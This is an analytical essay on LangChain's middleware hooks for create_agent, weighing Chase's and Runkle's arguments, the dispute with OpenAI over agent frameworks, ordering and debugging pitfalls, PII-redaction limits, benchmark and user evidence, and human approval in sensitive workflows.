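Chase describes a common design in which a framework offers an agent that takes a model, a prompt and some tools. The agent keeps gaining settings, until a developer who wants to see or change its behaviour has to edit the framework's source code. He says the original LangChain agent had this design and "didn't provide enough control back then, and it doesn't now". Apart from middleware, create_agent has the same basic design.

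### Chase's argument

Chase's case for middleware combines the April post with his essay of October 2025:

1. Agents often fail because the model receives the wrong context, or too little of it.
2. A developer who wants a reliable agent therefore needs control over what goes into each model call, and over the steps that produce it.
3. Ready-made agents hide these things.
4. Hooks give the developer control over them and leave the simple loop in place.

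If all this is right, a developer can start with create_agent and keep it when the demonstration becomes a product.

Chase supports the first premise mainly with his company's experience. He also cites a LangChain survey in which people building agents named "performance quality" as the main obstacle to putting more of them into production. The survey is evidence that agents perform poorly, but it doesn't show why they do.

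His list of causes is more useful. It includes short system prompts, vague requests from users, missing tools, poor tool descriptions and badly formatted tool results. Developers can fix a short prompt or a poor description in almost any framework by rewriting it. They need hooks mostly for context that changes during a run, such as which tools to offer a particular user or how much of a long history to keep. So the first premise supports using middleware for only some failures.

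The second premise is plausible, but control over context doesn't guarantee reliability. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Chase points out that a developer can't know what the context will be at step 14 of a run, because any of the 13 earlier steps could have added something unexpected. A hook can edit the context at step 14, but the developer has to write the hook beforehand, without knowing what the context will contain.

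### Control by developers and control by people

These premises are about a developer's control over the program, but people who worry about controlling agents usually mean whether a person can predict, stop or correct what the agent does.

An agent can give developers control without giving it to users, or the reverse. The developer of an email assistant might choose every word of the assistant's context but give the user no way to stop it from sending a message. A closed product might ask the user to approve every message but let developers change nothing.

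Developers can use the approval middleware to give a reviewer some control over the agent, within the limits described in the previous section. Runkle's promise of fine-grained control at every step is easy to misread, because developers can run code at every step but the model still decides what to attempt. A year after the release, Dina quoted Chase as saying that the agent's behaviour "is the hard part to control".

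### Floors and ceilings

In his April post, Chase compares frameworks by their floors and ceilings. A framework with a low floor is easy for beginners, and one with a high ceiling puts few limits on what experts can build. In his view, ready-made agents have a low floor and a low ceiling. Workflow frameworks, in which the developer sets the order of steps, have a high ceiling but also a high floor, because the developer has to write much of the logic.

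In April, Chase's remedy was LangGraph. He compared ready-made agents to Keras, a simplified interface for building neural networks, and said such tools should sit on top of a lower-level framework so that developers don't outgrow them. LangChain already offered this, since the older create_react_agent ran on LangGraph too. But developers who reached its limits had to abandon that agent and build their own graph. Middleware is meant to let more of them keep using the ready-made agent.

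How much control middleware gives developers depends on what they want to change. In its September 2025 post, LangChain named three things developers want more control over as their agents become more complex: the agent state, the model's input and the sequence of steps. Middleware gives them good control over the first two but less over the sequence, because hooks run only at fixed points and can jump to only three places.

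Chase describes a different sequence in a later talk, Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*. A research system breaks a question into subquestions, sends them out separately and then works on each. A developer could put the whole sequence in one tool and give it to create_agent, but the sequence is easier to follow as a LangGraph graph.

Middleware therefore resolves much of the April doubt about context, but developers who need an unusual sequence of steps still depend on LangGraph. Chase similarly places middleware between off-the-shelf harnesses and fully custom designs.

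### The dispute with OpenAI

Chase wrote the April post in response to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*. The passage he disputes criticizes "declarative" frameworks, in which developers define every branch and loop in advance as a graph. OpenAI argues that this becomes cumbersome as workflows grow more complex. It calls its own Agents SDK more flexible because developers write the logic as ordinary code and don't have to plan the whole graph first. The passage doesn't name LangGraph, but Chase took it as a description of his product and wrote that it had initially angered him.

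Chase replied that OpenAI had mixed up separate questions. In LangGraph, developers declare the connections between steps, but each step is normal Python or TypeScript, and the path through the graph can depend on what happens during the run. He said the Agents SDK is just a ready-made agent with its logic hidden. He also wrote that the SDK allows only 10% of what LangGraph does, but gave no basis for that figure.

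OpenAI and Chase used "flexible" differently. OpenAI meant that developers don't have to decide every path in advance, while Chase meant the range of systems they can build. Chase has the better argument about range, because a graph can contain the agent loop, as it does in create_agent. But OpenAI had a point about effort, and Chase conceded in October that LangGraph was harder to learn.

Latent Space's *In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph* says the disagreement is between people who trust a big model to take charge and people who want to write the steps in code. It calls Chase's argument balanced for someone with an obvious stake, because he wants developers to have both options.

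Six months later the two companies' products looked much more alike. OpenAI's guide includes an early example of a weather agent with a short instruction and a get_weather tool, and LangChain's announcement of 1.0 opened with almost the same agent. LangChain also wasn't alone in attaching code to the loop. OpenAI's diagram of an agent includes hooks, and Chase says in his later talk that the hooks and plugins in coding agents do essentially what middleware does.

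### Order and debugging

The old agent's settings depended on one another. Middleware depends on order, so developers may have exchanged one set of dependencies for another.

Runkle sees it as an advantage that different teams can own different middleware, but somebody still has to be responsible for the order of the list. For example, a company's security team might maintain the redaction middleware while another team maintains a logger, with both using before_model. If the logger comes first in the list, it records customers' email addresses before the redaction middleware removes them, even though each team's code works correctly when tested alone.

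This still improves on the old design because the order appears in one place and the same rules apply to every piece. Developers can also test the complete list, for example by using a fake email address and checking what ends up in the log.

Debugging raises a similar concern, because an agent's bad answer may come from the model, a tool or any of the hooks that ran in between. Chase told Sequoia that when users report a problem with Deep Agents, his team asks for a trace, a step-by-step record of the run, because the code alone doesn't show what happened. LangSmith records these, though using traces makes sense whichever product a developer chooses.

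A developer who wrote the loop by hand would still need code for retries, redaction and approval, and that code could also go wrong. Middleware keeps each of these functions separate, but developers may use ready-made middleware without reading it. For example, the summarization middleware by default trims the text passed to the summarizing model, which is the kind of hidden decision about context that Chase complained about in April. He endorsed Anthropic's advice that anyone using a framework should understand the underlying code, and this applies to middleware too.

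### When a framework is too much

Some applications don't need a framework. In *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability*, Chase (2026) says that every time models improve, people ask whether developers still need one. He concedes that for a simple request to a model, "adding a framework may be too heavy handed". He also names three LangSmith customers, Clay, Harvey and Vanta, that don't use LangChain's open-source frameworks.

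Chase defends frameworks by saying they spare developers repetitive code, build in good practices and give large teams a common way of working. He sees some truth in the criticism that AI changes too fast for standards to form, and says his company has built three generations of frameworks in three years. But he thinks waiting for the field to settle is a losing strategy.

The basic agent loop takes little code, so a developer with two tools and no need to save or pause a run gains little from create_agent. It becomes more useful as requirements accumulate. Retrying a failed call is easy to write by hand, but pausing for approval and resuming the next day on another server is much harder. The help with pausing and resuming comes mainly from LangGraph.

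### Will better models do the work?

A more serious objection is that models will soon do middleware's work themselves. According to Latent Space, people who work closely with the big AI companies have seen a new model make hundreds of hours of work on hand-tuned workflows obsolete overnight. It also cites the researcher Hyung Won Chung, who observed that added structure helps in the short term but tends to be outperformed as models scale up. The blog post *Harness Engineering* gives the example of the agent company Manus, which rewrote its system five times in six months and gained most from removing structure.

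LangChain staff expect some middleware to become obsolete. In March 2026 Runkle predicted that models will eventually handle summarization, tool selection and output trimming themselves. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes middleware that counts an agent's edits to each file and suggests that the agent reconsider its approach after too many edits to one file. Trivedy expects models to eventually stop needing such guardrails.

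About two weeks after Runkle's forecast, Chase (2026) wrote in *Your harness, your memory* that the idea of models absorbing more and more of the scaffolding "is not true". He agrees that much of the scaffolding of 2023 is no longer necessary, but says other kinds have replaced it. He also argues that when a provider builds web search into its service, the search is part of a small harness behind the service, not part of the model. By that definition a model can hardly absorb anything, so his disagreement with Runkle is partly about definitions and smaller than it looks.

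As evidence, Chase points to the leaked source code of Claude Code, which ran to 512,000 lines. This shows that Anthropic invests heavily in its harness, but not how many of those lines a better model would still need.

In April 2025, Chase wanted developers to control what the model sees. He later told VentureBeat that harnesses increasingly give the model itself "more control over context engineering". If models become better at choosing their own context, developers will have less reason to manage it through hooks, but they will still need hooks to enforce rules that the model must not be able to ignore.

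### Rules that must run every time

This is Runkle's main reason for thinking middleware will last. She argues that redacting personal data and moderating content can't be left to a prompt, because these policies "have to fire every time". For example, she says "You can't prompt your way to HIPAA compliance", referring to the American law that protects health information.

The argument is sound within limits. A model may occasionally fail to follow an instruction, and a summary that replaces the early messages may omit it. Code in a hook runs regardless of the model's output, provided the developer has put it in the right places and no other middleware skips it.

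But a check that always runs can still give the wrong result. LangChain's sample phone detector misses numbers with a bracketed area code. The built-in detectors would also let through the sentence "Maria Lopez has diabetes", since names and diagnoses don't follow a fixed pattern. So PIIMiddleware alone wouldn't achieve HIPAA compliance either.

Fixed patterns have one advantage over prompts. They make the same mistake on the same text, so a developer can find it in testing, correct it and expect the correction to hold. Content moderation is harder because judging whether a message is harmful usually takes a model. The hook can guarantee that the model checks the message, but the model can still be wrong, as Anthropic's figures for its auto mode illustrate.

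### Evidence from use

Deep Agents is the best evidence that hooks can support a complex agent. According to Runkle, even its file access and subagents (helper agents with their own separate context) are middleware. LangChain also said in September 2025 that it had checked that middleware could reproduce several of its other agent designs. These examples all come from LangChain's own engineers, so they don't show how easily other people can do the same with hooks.

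Trivedy reports that his team raised its coding agent's score on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks, from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, a gain of roughly 12 tasks. The agent runs on Deep Agents. One piece of middleware gave it a map of its working directory at the start, and another reminded it to verify its work before finishing.

The team changed the prompt and tools as well, so we can't tell from the result how much middleware contributed. The score also depended heavily on the amount of reasoning. The agent scored 53.9% at the highest setting, where it often ran out of time, and 63.6% at the next one down. The team studied the agent's errors on the same benchmark it used to report the gains, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other work.

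The evidence from customers is weak. Runkle's announcement quotes Ankur Bhatt, head of AI at the software company Rippling, who says the new agent and middleware make LangChain "far more flexible than before". But Bhatt was comparing 1.0 with earlier versions, the quote appeared in LangChain's own publicity, and Rippling had only begun building with the new features. Customer lists are even weaker evidence. In October 2025 Chase named Vanta and Harvey among the companies whose agents LangChain's technologies power, but four months later he wrote that neither uses its open-source frameworks.

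Outside developers have generally liked middleware. Engineers at Microsoft (2024) complained that LangChain's abstractions led to "messy workarounds" when they wanted to change an agent's default prompts, the way it described tools to the model, or its data validation. Developers can now change all three directly with hooks. A later post on Microsoft's developer blog calls middleware the new feature its author is most excited about. *Langchain 1.0* (2025), by an independent developer, says agent frameworks often add more complexity than they remove in large companies, but calls middleware simple and effective.

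The most detailed criticism comes from *Lessons Learned from Upgrading to LangChain 1.0 in Production*, by a developer who had used the new version for two months. The author calls middleware "a game changer", though in a passage about features still to explore. The author was less satisfied with Deep Agents, because its default middleware added noticeable delay and gave no way to switch off unwanted pieces or control when they ran. Deep Agents also placed any custom middleware after the defaults. The author recommends plain create_agent to anyone who wants more control.

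Chase had made the same complaint about ready-made agents, and here it applies to a product built from middleware. Hooks give control to whoever chooses the middleware, and in Deep Agents LangChain had chosen much of it. The author also found create_agent less flexible than its predecessor in one way. It no longer accepted agent state defined with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, so the author had to write a converter.

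None of these developers compared the same agent with and without middleware. Their reports suggest that middleware is pleasant to use and more adaptable than what LangChain offered before, but not that it makes agents more reliable than a well-written loop would.

### Sensitive work

In LangChain's announcement, Runkle recommends LangGraph, not create_agent, for "sensitive workflows which necessitate more oversight / human in the loop", but also presents the approval middleware as essential for agents that make sensitive transactions.

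The two recommendations are compatible if approval and predictability are separate needs. If a bank wants an agent to handle refunds, approval middleware can make every payment wait for an employee. The bank may also require the system to check the customer's identity and then the account before proposing a payment. A developer could enforce this with hooks that hide the payment tool until both checks have succeeded. But a developer who does this for every step has written a fixed workflow spread across several hooks, which an auditor would find harder to read than a graph.

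Chase has met customers with this concern. In his later talk, he says that many in financial services find Deep Agents "way too scary" and prefer a custom design they can control. In *3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph*, Runkle and Chase (2026) call agents, loops and graphs "implementation details". The choice between a loop and a graph matters more than that phrase implies for a bank that has to show in advance what its system will do.
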